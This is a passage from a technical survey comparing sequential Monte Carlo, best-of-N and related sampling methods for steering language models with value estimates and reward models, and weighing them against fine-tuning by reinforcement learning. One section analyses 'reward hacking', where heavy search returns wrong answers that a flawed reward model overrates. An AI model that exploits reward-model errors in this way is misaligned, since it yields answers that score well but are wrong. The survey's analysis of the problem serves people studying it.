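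Repeating this converges to the target with as few as two particles, whereas ordinary SMC converges only as the number of particles grows. The guarantee also assumes enough rounds to make the error from filling in many tokens at once negligible. But convergence can be slow because of ancestral collapse. With two equally weighted particles and ten resamplings, the new particle's own first round of tokens survives to the end in only one of 1,024 runs on average, and the program then picks that particle half the time. Most iterations therefore revise only the later rounds. When Dang and colleagues compared ways to use a fixed amount of computation, a single iteration with more particles worked best when that amount was small. Two or four iterations worked better once extra particles stopped helping much.

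Markovic-Voronov and colleagues revise particles during an SMC run with rejuvenation moves. After resampling, their program regenerates the last few blocks of each low-reward duplicate. It samples short continuations of the old and new versions to estimate their prospects, then accepts or rejects the new version by a Metropolis–Hastings rule. This restores variety near the end of the text but does not recover an opening that the population lost much earlier.

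The combined procedure no longer targets a single distribution, because the SMC stage sharpens each next-token distribution separately, while the rejuvenation moves target a sharpened distribution over whole sequences. Moving only low-reward particles also breaks detailed balance, because a particle that improves enough cannot move back.

### How the costs compare

The table shows how the proven upper bounds grow with length when each step is a block of text. It leaves out constants and logarithmic factors in $H$. All four methods converge to the target only if they use the exact final reward.

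| Method | Total work | Parallel time | Dependence on TV error δ | Accuracy needed from V̂ | Other required knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMC | H² | H | 1/δ | Bellman error of order 1/H | None |
| SMC with rejection loop | H² | H | log(1/δ) | Within a constant factor | A bound on that factor |
| VGB | H² per run, H³ per complete output | H² | log(1/δ) | Within a constant factor | Bounds on step-level coverage and on that factor |
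| Corrected guidance | H³ | H | log(1/δ) | Bellman error of order 1/H | None |

Reducing the allowed error $\delta$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 multiplies the bound for plain SMC by 100, but only doubles the factor $\log(1/\delta)$ in the other bounds. The hidden constants also matter. If $L$ is the largest factor by which $\hat V$ can change in one step, Zhu and Lu's bound for SMC contains a factor of $L^6$, while their bound for corrected guidance contains only $L$.

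Requiring a Bellman error of order $1/H$ is stricter than requiring accuracy within a constant factor. An error this small keeps $\hat V$ within a constant factor of $V^*$ at every length, but an estimate that is always within 10% of $V^*$ can have a Bellman error of about 20% at every step.

Graphics processors can extend many texts at once, so parallel time matters. SMC needs only $H$ rounds, and corrected guidance can generate all its proposals in parallel before deciding which to accept. VGB must finish each move before starting the next, so running several walks at once does not shorten any of them. Golowich and colleagues show that a particle method can reproduce VGB's walk. This might offer a way to parallelise it, but they do not know how generally this would be efficient.

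### What revision still needs

Revising text doesn't help if the scores contain no useful information. Suppose the only acceptable output is one particular string of 100 random bits, and $\hat V$ is 0 for the first 50 bits and exact after that. Its absolute error is always below $10^{-15}$, yet a program would need about $10^{15}$ attempts to find a text with a positive score. Rohatgi and colleagues use this example to show that a small absolute error is not enough. A small average relative error on base-model outputs is not enough either, because the estimate can still be useless on the rare texts that matter under the target. This is a problem because training usually uses base-model outputs. Zhu and Lu prove that with a fixed Bellman error, the worst-case computation grows exponentially with length for any method that only samples from the base model and queries $\hat V$.

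These methods also need adequate step-level coverage. In the earlier lemma example, deleting a wrong step only gives the program another 1-in-1,000 chance. A better proposal could raise those odds, as it does for SMC.

VGB's bracket and Python experiments used outputs of at most 32 tokens. For a 1,000-token solution, a walk that moves one token at a time would need about a million moves, even with exact scores. Splitting the solution into 20 blocks of 50 tokens would reduce this to about 400 moves, but the base model would have to get all 50 tokens of a block right in a single draw.

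## Does more accurate sampling give better answers?

The bounds so far concern how closely a sampler matches the tilted target $\pi^*$, but most users care more about whether the answer is correct. Comparing the two requires measuring sampling error, which is hard unless the target is known.

### Experiments with a known target

Golowich and colleagues met this condition in the story-writing test described earlier. The base model and the target were both Qwen3-0.6B, with different prompts, so $V^*$ was exactly the ratio of a text's probabilities under the two prompts.

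Nobody needs SMC for this task, because using the target prompt gives exact samples directly. Those samples make it possible to check SMC's output.

To measure the error, Golowich and colleagues calculated the average log-probability of the token at each position under both prompts, then added up the absolute differences between the averages for SMC's outputs and those for exact samples. The total is zero if the two distributions are the same, but it can also be zero if they differ, because it compares only averages. A low value is therefore weaker evidence that the distributions match than a low TV error.

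The earlier test used exact scores and varied the step-level mismatch. A second experiment removed the mismatch and made the scores wrong. The base and target prompts were identical, so $V^*$ was 1 everywhere, and a program that ignored the scores would have sampled perfectly. The value estimate instead favoured one of 50 other styles, such as a news article:

$$\hat V(y_{1:h}) = \left(\frac{p(y_{1:h} \mid \text{style prompt})}{p(y_{1:h} \mid \text{target prompt})}\right)^{2(1-h/H)}.$$

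The outputs had 64 tokens. At token 32 the exponent was 1, so the intermediate target was exactly the model's distribution for the wrong style. The exponent then fell to zero, which left SMC 32 tokens to undo the effect of the wrong style. With 32 particles, the sampling error was larger for styles whose text was further from the target in KL divergence (correlation 0.81 across the 50 styles). Other sets of prompts and a smaller exponent gave similar results.

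Golowich and colleagues also varied the number of particles from 2 to 128, using the same kind of misleading scores. SMC's error fell as the number of particles grew, and it was consistently lower than the error of best-of-N or sequential importance sampling with the same value estimates.

These experiments support the theory's account of what makes sampling hard, but they do not test the size of its bounds. Even with exact scores and no mismatch, the general bound for SMC is $H/\sqrt N$. For 64 tokens and 32 particles that is about 11, whereas TV cannot exceed 1. The bound falls below 1 only with more than 4,096 particles. Golowich and colleagues add that the chi-square divergences in their experiments were much larger than the number of particles, yet SMC still made good use of the scores. The quantities in the bound can therefore help predict which of two tasks will be harder to sample,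 but the bound is too loose to determine how many particles a task needs.

### Less accurate value estimates, more correct answers

For mathematics problems, the target is the base model's distribution over correct solutions. Golowich and colleagues used a small Qwen2.5 base model and a 7-billion-parameter PRM for the scores. They ran SMC with 32 particles and resampled between blocks of up to 64 tokens on MATH500, or 128 on AIME. They cut each block back to the last natural break, such as a full stop or new line, because the PRM's scores were often unreliable for text that stopped mid-sentence.

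SMC and best-of-N both returned the candidate with the highest final PRM score, so they differed only in how they produced candidates. Each method ran 100 times on every problem. SMC was at least as accurate as best-of-N on the vast majority of MATH500 problems and more accurate on most AIME problems.

Earlier papers had reported only averages, which could have hidden many problems where SMC did worse. SMC can do worse because resampling can leave all the candidates with the same mistaken opening. With 100 runs, each method's standard error on one problem can be as high as five percentage points, so some of the remaining cases where SMC did worse may be noise.

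Golowich and colleagues then changed the PRM's temperature on ten MATH500 problems. A lower temperature pushes its scores closer to 0 or 1. At each temperature, they estimated the chi-square divergence between the intermediate distributions implied by $V^*$ and by the PRM, and measured how often a randomly chosen final particle was correct. Accuracy was often higher when the divergence was larger, the opposite of what the theory would suggest.

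They suggest that sharper scores remove more of the wrong partial solutions but also some kinds of correct ones. The chi-square divergence heavily penalises the missing solutions, but their absence may not matter to a user who needs only one correct answer.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose half of the base model's partial solutions take a sound approach that succeeds 80% of the time, and the other half take a shaky approach that succeeds 20% of the time. Resampling once with the exact values puts 80% of the particles on the sound approach. If the base model finishes them with no further selection, 68% of the solutions are correct. Raising the values to the fourth power puts 99.6% of the particles on the sound approach and increases accuracy to nearly 80%. But the chi-square divergence rises from 0 to 9.9, because the population now includes almost none of the correct solutions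 that take the shaky approach.

The theorems assume that the program has an exact final reward, which would filter out wrong solutions in either case. On the mathematics problems, the program had only the PRM. The experiment was also small, and it compared different temperatures of a single PRM, so it does not show that a badly trained PRM would be better than a well-trained one.

Departing from $V^*$ can also help in the other direction. Feng, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, looked for the intermediate targets that make the next importance weights least variable when the base model is the proposal. Write $\hat\pi_h$ for the intermediate target after $h$ steps. The average squared weight at step $h$ is

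$$\sum_{y_{1:h}} \frac{\hat\pi_h(y_{1:h})^2}{\hat\pi_{h-1}(y_{1:h-1})\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid y_{1:h-1})}.$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the choice of $\hat\pi_{h-1}$ that minimises this is

$$\hat\pi_{h-1}(y_{1:h-1}) \propto \sqrt{\sum_{y_h} \frac{\hat\pi_h(y_{1:h})^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid y_{1:h-1})}}.$$

For a yes/no reward, working backwards from the last step gives $\hat\pi_h \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\sqrt{V^*}$ at every earlier step. A partial solution with four times the chance of success therefore gets only twice the score. On MATH500, Feng and colleagues found that using the square root of their value estimate gave higher accuracy than using the estimate itself.

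Sharper scores worked better in one experiment and flatter scores in the other, perhaps because the two measured success differently. Golowich and colleagues checked a single random particle, which is more likely to be correct if weak partial solutions have been removed. Feng and colleagues took a vote among 240 solutions, and a vote benefits from variety. Neither paper tested this explanation.

The bounds can still guarantee accuracy. If every output of the target is correct, a sampler within 0.05 of it in TV is correct at least 95% of the time. But a sampler can also be accurate when it is far from the target. If a problem has 1,000 equally likely correct solutions, a program that always returns the same one has perfect accuracy but a TV error of 0.999. The bounds are most useful to someone who needs a representative sample, for example to generate varied test cases or to estimate how often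 an event occurs. They are a poor way to choose a PRM for a user who wants one correct answer. Golowich and colleagues conclude that a theory of finding one correct answer should require a sampler to cover only part of the target.

### Tasks where better approximation helped

*Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* measured approximation accuracy and task performance on four tasks, and found that the two tended to improve together. The tasks were writing a formal goal for a planning problem, designing a drug-like molecule, writing data-science code in Python and writing database queries. All four used a slower check of the kind described earlier, such as simulating the plan, and all but the Python task also used a grammar to block illegal tokens.

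The table gives results with ten particles. The scores are accuracies, except for molecules, which are scored from 0 to 1 on a standard measure of drug-likeness. The Python task had no blocking bias to correct.

| Task | Base model | Grammar only | Grammar and slower check | Same, with weights corrected for blocking | Full SMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning goals | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
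| Molecules | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Python | 0.21 | – | – | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Database queries | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The last two columns differ only in resampling. To see whether resampling also improved the approximation, the researchers chose one problem from each task and compared how far each method's outputs diverged from the target, measured by KL divergence. Resampling significantly reduced the divergence on the planning and Python problems, where it also raised the scores. For database queries, it did not significantly change the divergence or the scores.

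Molecules are an exception, since resampling raised their average score from 0.40 to 0.58 without significantly changing the divergence. The weight correction brought outputs closer to the target, but once the slower check was in place, it improved the score only for database queries. The paper attributes its performance gains to better approximation. Its results support this as a tendency, but one problem per task is limited evidence.

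The researchers also tested whether the target itself gave more probability to better answers. They grouped particles with the same meaning, added up their weights, and calculated the correlation between a group's weight and its score. For planning goals, the correlation was 0.14 with the grammar and corrected weights alone, and 0.79 with full SMC. For molecules it rose from 0.22 to 0.83, and for Python only from 0.22 to 0.37. For database queries it was 0.81 in both cases.

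The accuracy of the approximation may have mattered more here than in the mathematics experiments because the checks were programs that tested part of what makes an answer correct, whereas a PRM's score is a learned estimate. The planning check even had access to a correct plan. Sampling more accurately from a target is more likely to improve answers when the target reliably favours correct ones.

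SMC also needed fewer particles than importance sampling. Five particles with resampling did at least as well as 50 without it on every task except planning, where ten were enough to beat 50. The slower checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token.

### Gains flatten as the population grows

Puri and colleagues compared methods on MATH500 with a budget of 64 solutions per problem. The tree search in the table is a form of beam search that explores several separate trees.

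| Base model | One greedy answer | Best-of-64 | Tree search | Particle filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.8% | 46.6% | 52.8% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.9% | 58.6% | 65.7% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 70.0% | 82.6% | 83.4% | 85.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.6% | 83.0% | 85.4% | 87.0% |

The particle filter beat best-of-64 by 13 to 16 percentage points with the general-purpose Llama models, but by only 3 to 4 points with the Qwen models, which were already trained for mathematics. It also led on AIME 2024, but by at most three problems out of only 30.

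With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a particle filter with eight particles matched a tree search with a budget of 128. But each doubling of the number of particles tended to raise the score by less. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model passed GPT-4o's score of 76.2% with four particles, so the first two doublings added more than six points, and the next four added at most nine. The 7-billion-parameter model matched o1-preview's score of 87.0% with 32 particles and scored the same with 64.

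Using the budget for repeated passes instead made little difference. With four rounds of particle Gibbs at 16 particles each, the larger Qwen model scored 87.2%, a gain of one correct answer out of 500.

Feng and colleagues combined SMC with voting. They trained a value estimate on base-model solutions, resampled up to five times per solution in groups of 40, and took a weighted vote among 240 final answers.

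| Base model, on MATH500 | Plain vote | Best weighted vote without resampling | Plain vote after resampling | Weighted vote after resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llemma-7B | 41.2% | 43.6% | 44.2% | 46.4% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 52.8% | 55.2% | 55.6% | 60.8% |

Plain voting chose among the candidates in the same way with and without resampling, so its better results with resampling show that the candidates themselves improved. Groups of 10, 20, 40 and 80 all clearly outperformed the methods without resampling, so most of the benefit did not require a large interacting population.

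*Self-Rewarding Sequential Monte Carlo for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy with one, two, three and four particles. Its method weights particles by the model's own token probabilities and was the baseline in the earlier experiments on lost lineages. The table gives the average accuracy over two mathematics and two programming benchmarks.

| Model | 1 particle | 2 particles | 3 particles | 4 particles |
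|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-1.5 | 49.3% | 51.7% | 51.4% | 52.1% |
| Dream-7B | 51.9% | 53.9% | 55.6% | 56.4% |

Most of LLaDA's improvement came from adding a second particle. Its accuracy on the MATH benchmark was 38.2% with one particle and 41.8% with two, three or four. Dream improved more steadily. Using several particles can help because the most probable particle at the start of a block is not always the most probable at the end. Luo and colleagues found that the two differed in about 28% of the blocks they examined.

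A test of open-ended writing with up to 16 particles measured perplexity, which is how poorly another language model, GPT-2 Large, predicts the text. Perplexity fell from 46.8 with one particle to 25.8 with four, 22.7 with eight and 20.5 with 16. Best-of-N reached only 38.6 with the same computation as four particles. Lower perplexity does not necessarily mean better writing, because the method is designed to favour text to which a language model assigns high probability. Entropy, a measure of variety, also fell from 5.33 to 5.00.

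Accuracy should flatten somewhat as particles are added, because each extra particle usually reduces sampling error by less. Accuracy also has a ceiling, because as $N$ grows, SMC approaches the accuracy of its target, which is below 100% if the reward accepts some wrong answers.

### When the final reward is wrong

Errors in the scores for unfinished text cancel out of SMC's final weights, but those in the final reward do not, because that reward is part of the target distribution.

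Combining step scores badly can introduce such errors. If each score estimates the chance of eventual success, multiplying them penalises long solutions. Five scores of 0.9 give a product of 0.59, and ten give 0.35. Feng and colleagues found that the product performed consistently poorly with scores of this kind, and that using only the last score worked best. With scores that estimated whether each step was correct, using the lowest score worked best, and the product did nearly as well.

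Reward models can also overrate particular answers. Suppose 5% of the base model's answers are correct, and another 0.1% are wrong but get the highest reward. The remaining wrong answers get the lowest reward. Best-of-N returns a correct answer if its draws include at least one correct answer and no overrated one, which has probability $0.999^N - 0.949^N$.

| Draws | Chance that best-of-N is correct |
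|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 77 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% |

More search improves results at first by finding correct answers, but later makes them worse by finding answers that the reward model scores too highly. People call this reward hacking, although the program is only following the reward model's scores.

Puri and colleagues argue that sampling is more robust than search when the reward model is imperfect, because sampling does not assume that the highest-scoring answer is correct. In this example, how robust sampling is depends on the size of the scores. Suppose ordinary wrong answers score 0, correct ones 1 and overrated ones 2. Exact sampling from the exponential tilt then gives a correct answer 12% of the time at $\beta = 1$, 45% at the best setting, $\beta \approx 0.29$, and only 0.2% at $\beta = 0.1$. Raising $\beta$ tempers the reward, which produces fewer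 overrated answers but more ordinary wrong ones. No value of $\beta$ does as well as best-of-77.

If the overrated answers scored 1.1 instead of 2, sampling at $\beta = 0.1$ would be correct 95% of the time. Best-of-N's results would not change, because they depend only on the order of the scores. With a yes/no verifier that accepted both the correct and the overrated answers, exact sampling would be correct 98% of the time, and extra computation would not reduce accuracy.

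### How much search is best?

Sriraman and Block analyse the trade-off in best-of-N. They measure success by the win rate, the chance that a method's output has a higher true reward than a fresh output from the base model, with ties counting half. They measure the reward model's error, $\varepsilon$, by how often it ranks two base-model outputs differently from the true reward. A pair that is tied under only one of the two rewards counts half. In the example above, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.001.

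Let $\pi_c$ be any distribution that one would like to match. Up to a constant factor, the win rate of best-of-N falls short of that of $\pi_c$ by at most

$$N\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon) + \sum_y \max\big(0,\ \pi_c(y) - M\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big), \qquad M = \frac{N}{\log(1/\varepsilon)}.$$

The term with $N\varepsilon$ is the loss from reward hacking. It grows with $N$ because best-of-N can make a misjudged output up to $N$ times as common as under the base model. The sum is the loss from too little search. It measures the part of $\pi_c$ that remains out of reach because it lies on outputs that $\pi_c$ produces more than $M$ times as often as the base model does.

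Ignoring logarithms, the sum is at most about $D_{\chi^2}(\pi_c \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})/N$. The two costs then balance at

$$N \approx \sqrt{\frac{D_{\chi^2}(\pi_c \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}{\varepsilon}},$$

where the total is proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon\,D_{\chi^2}}$. Reducing the reward model's error to a quarter doubles the best number of draws and halves the guaranteed shortfall. Sriraman and Block also prove that no other way of choosing among base-model samples can have a substantially better worst-case guarantee.

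An earlier analysis was less favourable to best-of-N. As Sriraman and Block describe it, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured success by the average true reward and the reward model's error by its mean squared error. Under these measures, best-of-N is suboptimal even when $N$ is chosen optimally. A more complicated method that penalises chi-square divergence from the base model is optimal, and it does not get worse as $N$ grows. But Huang and colleagues found that a well-tuned best-of-N is optimal for yes/no rewards. In their experiments, it mostly beat the more complicated method, either in quality or in the number of samples needed.

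The two measures disagree most about rare outputs with extreme rewards. Suppose 0.1% of outputs are worth 1,000 points and the rest about 1. A method that never finds the valuable outputs loses half of the average reward, but its win rate falls by only 0.05 percentage points. Sriraman and Block prefer the win rate because people usually train reward models on comparisons, which show which answer is better but not by how much. The win rate is a reasonable choice for ordinary conversation, but it is less suitable when a rare mistake could do great harm, because a dangerous answer counts as just one loss.

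Sriraman and Block also propose a simple way to stop extra draws from doing harm. The program draws $N$ outputs and returns a random one from the top $N/M$, instead of always returning the highest-scoring one. Up to a constant factor, the shortfall in win rate is then at most

$$M\varepsilon + \sum_y \max\big(0,\ \pi_c(y) - M\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big) + \frac{1}{N}.$$

Now only $M$ controls how heavily the program relies on the reward model, so increasing $N$ can only improve the guarantee. In the earlier example, choosing from the top 5% ($M = 20$) gives a correct answer about 98% of the time when $N$ is large, while choosing from the top 0.1% ($M = 1{,}000$) would return almost only overrated answers. Sriraman and Block also show that the chi-square method can have an arbitrarily worse win rate than this method. However, they expect plain best-of-N to remain the usual choice where users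 can tune $N$.

Choosing $N$ or $M$ well requires a rough estimate of how often the reward model is wrong. A developer can get one by comparing the reward model's scores with trusted judgements on a sample of base-model outputs, but rare errors are easy to miss. If the reward model badly overrates 0.1% of outputs, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none of them.

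## How does steering a frozen model compare with fine-tuning it?

The methods so far leave the model's weights unchanged and use extra computation on every prompt. Fine-tuning uses computation in advance to change the weights, after which generating text takes no more computation than usual. The comparison is simplest for fine-tuning by reinforcement learning (RL) with a KL penalty, because it has the same target distribution as SMC.

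### Two ways to approximate one distribution

RL with a KL penalty maximises the objective $J_\beta$, whose unique optimum is the tilted target $\pi^*$. Korbak and colleagues describe this training as variational inference, which searches the distributions a network can represent for the one closest to the target. They class decoding methods as sampling-based inference, which produces approximate samples from the target without representing it explicitly.

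Done perfectly, the two would give identical results, because a frozen base model guided by the exact value function also samples from $\pi^*$.

A fine-tuned model may miss the target distribution because the network can't represent it, or because training stops short of the best distribution the network can represent. Drawing more outputs from the model corrects neither problem, whereas adding particles brings SMC closer to the target.

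RL also penalises some errors less than others. Its objective falls short of the optimum by $\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, where $\pi$ is the fine-tuned model and $\pi^*$ is the target. Suppose the target splits evenly between two kinds of solution, and the fine-tuned model reproduces one kind perfectly but never produces the other. This divergence is only $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, although half of the target's outputs are missing. The reverse divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi)$, is infinite. Distributional policy gradient (DPG), another fine-tuning method, minimises this reverse divergence, which heavily penalises dropping either kind of solution. But DPG needs samples from the target, or weighted samples that approximate them.

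### When does training pay for itself?

Let $c$ be the cost of generating one output and $F$ the cost of fine-tuning. Answering $Q$ queries with $N$ particles each costs $QNc$, while fine-tuning and then generating one output per query costs $F + Qc$. The two are equal at

$$Q = \frac{F}{(N-1)\,c}.$$

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common RL method for reasoning, gives a rough example. It generates a group of outputs for each training problem and raises the probability of those with above-average reward. Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating it, so generating an output and training on it takes about $4c$. If there are 7,500 problems, 16 outputs per problem and one pass through the data, then $F = 7{,}500 \times 16 \times 4c = 480{,}000c$.

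| Training | Break-even queries, 16 particles | Break-even queries, 64 particles |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 32,000 | 7,600 |
| Five passes | 160,000 | 38,000 |
| Five passes, repeated ten times to find good settings | 1.6 million | 380,000 |

The last row matters because RL can be unstable. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) lists the need for a suitable training set, a reliable reward and extensive searches for good settings among RL's drawbacks.

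The formula treats steering as free of training costs, which is true only if the scores come from a rule or an existing model. If training a value model costs $F_V$ and scoring one output costs $s$, the break-even point becomes

$$Q = \frac{F - F_V}{N(c+s) - c}.$$

With 16 particles, $s = c$ and a value model that takes a quarter as much compute to train as the fine-tuned model, one pass of GRPO uses less total compute than steering after about 11,600 queries. If training the value model takes more compute than fine-tuning, fine-tuning uses less in total from the first query.

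A value model and a fine-tuned model both learn from many prompts and apply what they learn to new ones, which is called amortisation. Particle sampling starts from scratch at every prompt, even if it has just solved a nearly identical problem. Fine-tuning therefore suits many similar queries with a stable reward. If a developer changed the reward every week, each fine-tuned model would have to save enough compute within a week to make up for its training.

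The factor $N-1$ is appropriate for a busy server, where each particle takes the place of another user's output. A processor that serves one user at a time would leave much of its capacity unused when generating a single output, so extra particles add less time. Azizi and colleagues found that Power-SMC with 64 particles took only 1.61 times as long as one ordinary output on MATH500, so the factor was 0.61 instead of 63. Peak memory use was 18.4 GB, 2.9 GB more than for a single output. If fine-tuning took 100 hours on the same processor and an ordinary output took 20 seconds, fine-tuning would start to save time after about 30,000 queries.

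### Why repeated updates can travel further

Fine-tuning can also approach a distant target in stages, because each update changes the model that generates the next batch of outputs. The cost formula does not account for this advantage.

Suppose each round applies a mild tilt of strength $1/b$ to the current model and then fits a new model to the result exactly, so that $\pi_{t+1} \propto \pi_t\,e^{r/b}$. After $K$ rounds the tilts have multiplied:

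$$\pi_K(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{K r(y)/b}.$$

This is the tilted target with $\beta = b/K$. A single round of reweighting could target the same distribution, but it would have only base-model outputs to reweight.

In an earlier example, the base model wrote 100 random bits and the target made each bit 1 with probability 0.7. Reweighting base-model outputs to match the target would take about 2.8 million samples, according to the variance-based estimate. Splitting the change into four equal tilts would raise the probability of a 1 from 0.5 to 0.553, 0.604, 0.654 and finally 0.7. For each tilt, $1 + D_{\chi^2}$ is about 3, so the effective sample size is about a third of the number of draws. In practice, each round of sampling and training also adds errors, which can accumulate.

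SMC also divides the work into stages, but each stage extends the text instead of strengthening the tilt. It would also handle this example easily if it had good scores for partial outputs. Repeated training has the advantage when only finished outputs have scores, as long as those scores distinguish better outputs from worse ones.

To see how much the extra distance can be worth, suppose that rewards under the base model follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The exponential tilt then raises the average reward by $\sigma^2/\beta$ and has a KL divergence of $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$ from the base model, so

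$$\text{gain in average reward} = \sigma\sqrt{2\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

Korbak and colleagues mention a similar square-root pattern in experiments on RL from human feedback, and say that their Bayesian account does not yet explain it. The normal case offers one possible explanation, and also implies that doubling the gain takes four times the KL divergence. Best-of-1,000 can move at most 5.9 nats from the base model, and moving four times as far would take at least 50 billion draws per query. A fine-tuned model that has moved this far still generates each output with the usual amount of compute.

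### Reinforcement learning also depends on the base model

Training in stages requires some success to build on. If all the outputs for a problem fail, GRPO has no better output to reinforce. With 16 outputs per problem, at least one success occurs 81% of the time if the model succeeds on 10% of attempts, 15% of the time if it succeeds on 1%, and 0.0016% of the time if it succeeds on one in a million. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* — 

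an overview from 2026 — cites a proof by Davis and Recht (2025) that no method in this family can make progress if the base model never produces a correct answer. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) takes up the same dependence in theory, through the base model's role in exploration.

Yue and colleagues (2025) provide the best-known evidence, from a study of RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the final answer. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), they argue that RL makes correct answers easier to sample but adds no fundamentally new reasoning patterns. The evidence uses pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ outputs is correct. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that standard RLVR often improves pass@1 but fails to improve pass@k at large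 $k$, and sometimes lowers it.

Fine-tuning can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. For example, suppose the base model solves half of the problems with probability 0.3 per attempt and the other half with probability 0.02. If training raises the first probability to 0.9 and lowers the second to 0, pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, while pass@256 falls from 99.7% to 50%.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identified 29 school mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but got right after RL. When sampled 64 times on each problem, the base model solved all 29 at least once. Its average success rate on a single attempt was already 23.5%, so these problems were not extremely hard for it. Because there were only 29 problems, the base model might still be unable to solve up to about 10% of problems like these.

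Later work disputes the stronger claim that RL can never extend what a model can solve. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts. The model learned to solve some of them during training, but it increasingly lost the ability to solve problems it could solve before, which hid the gain in overall pass@256. When the researchers restricted updates to the hardest group of training problems, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

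A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average will fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time, so 256 failures do not show that success has zero probability. A second set of 256 attempts would solve 23% of such problems without any training. Some of the newly solved problems could therefore be due to luck, although luck would not explain a higher pass@256 across a whole benchmark. The result is also consistent with the rule that neither reweighting nor RL can find outputs of exactly zero probability, since RL can still make very rare outputs common enough to use.

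Longer training and better-chosen problems seem to help. *Beyond the Black Box* describes work in which long training with periodic resets led models to strategies absent from the base model. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports a similar expansion on some difficult coding tasks and plateaus on others, and concludes that the limit depends on the base model, the task and the length of training. A curriculum, which orders problems by difficulty, could work by improving the proposal. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate on a hard one from one in a million to one in 100, the chance that a group of 16 outputs contains a success rises from almost zero to 15%.

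Studies of the models' internal activity also conflict. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features related to reasoning that appeared only later in training. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concluded that training changed the distribution of outputs but not the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors. Neither finding establishes which problems a model can solve, since a new internal feature may only raise the probability of a solution the model could already produce.

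### Measuring both against the same target

In 2024, Zhao and colleagues measured how far fine-tuned models and guided frozen models were from the same targets. They guided the frozen models with value estimates trained by contrastive twist learning, which fits the distribution of partial outputs at each length. They fine-tuned the other models with either proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which minimises $D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi^*)$ for a sampler $q$, or DPG, which minimises $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, q)$.

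The three tasks were the toxic stories and infilling described earlier, plus writing one-star product reviews. Each cell gives $D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi^*)$ followed by $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, q)$, in nats.

| Method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.04 / 0.87 | 19.37 / 14.07 |
| DPG | 1.09 / 1.12 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 13.27 / 4.90 |
| Frozen model with contrastive value estimates | 1.11 / 1.07 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 23.93 / 8.87 |

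On toxic stories, PPO had the lowest divergence in the direction it minimises, and the contrastive method had the lowest in the other direction, but the differences were small. On reviews, the guided frozen model had the lowest divergence in both directions.

The methods differed much more on infilling. By the $e^{\text{KL}}$ rule, importance sampling would need about 130 draws from the DPG model, 7,100 from the guided frozen model and 1.3 million from the PPO model. DPG could train on the exact samples available for this task, while PPO trained only on its own outputs.

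These numbers are for a single guided sequence, so they compare fine-tuned weights with learned value estimates without the correction that a population of particles would provide. The models were also tiny by current standards. In these results, neither approach was always closer to the target, and the training objective and the available samples mattered a great deal.

### Power sampling and GRPO

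More recent comparisons measure how often answers are correct. If RL mostly makes likely outputs more likely, a decoding program might achieve the same effect by sampling from the Power-SMC target, which is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^\alpha$. Karan and Du tested this idea without an external reward, using a Metropolis–Hastings method with $\alpha = 4$. Their program generates text in blocks of 192 tokens. After adding each block, it makes ten attempts to revise the text, each time regenerating everything after a random earlier position and then accepting or rejecting the new version.

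Markovic-Voronov and colleagues collected results for this method, Power-SMC, their own reward-guided SMC with the lookahead and rejuvenation moves described earlier, and GRPO models trained on mathematics problems. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems. GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and these tests used 198 of them. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

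| Model and benchmark | Base model | Low temperature | Power sampling | Power-SMC | Reward-guided SMC | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 71.6 | 79.0 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 68.3 | 87.8 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 31.3 | 38.4 | 35.4 |
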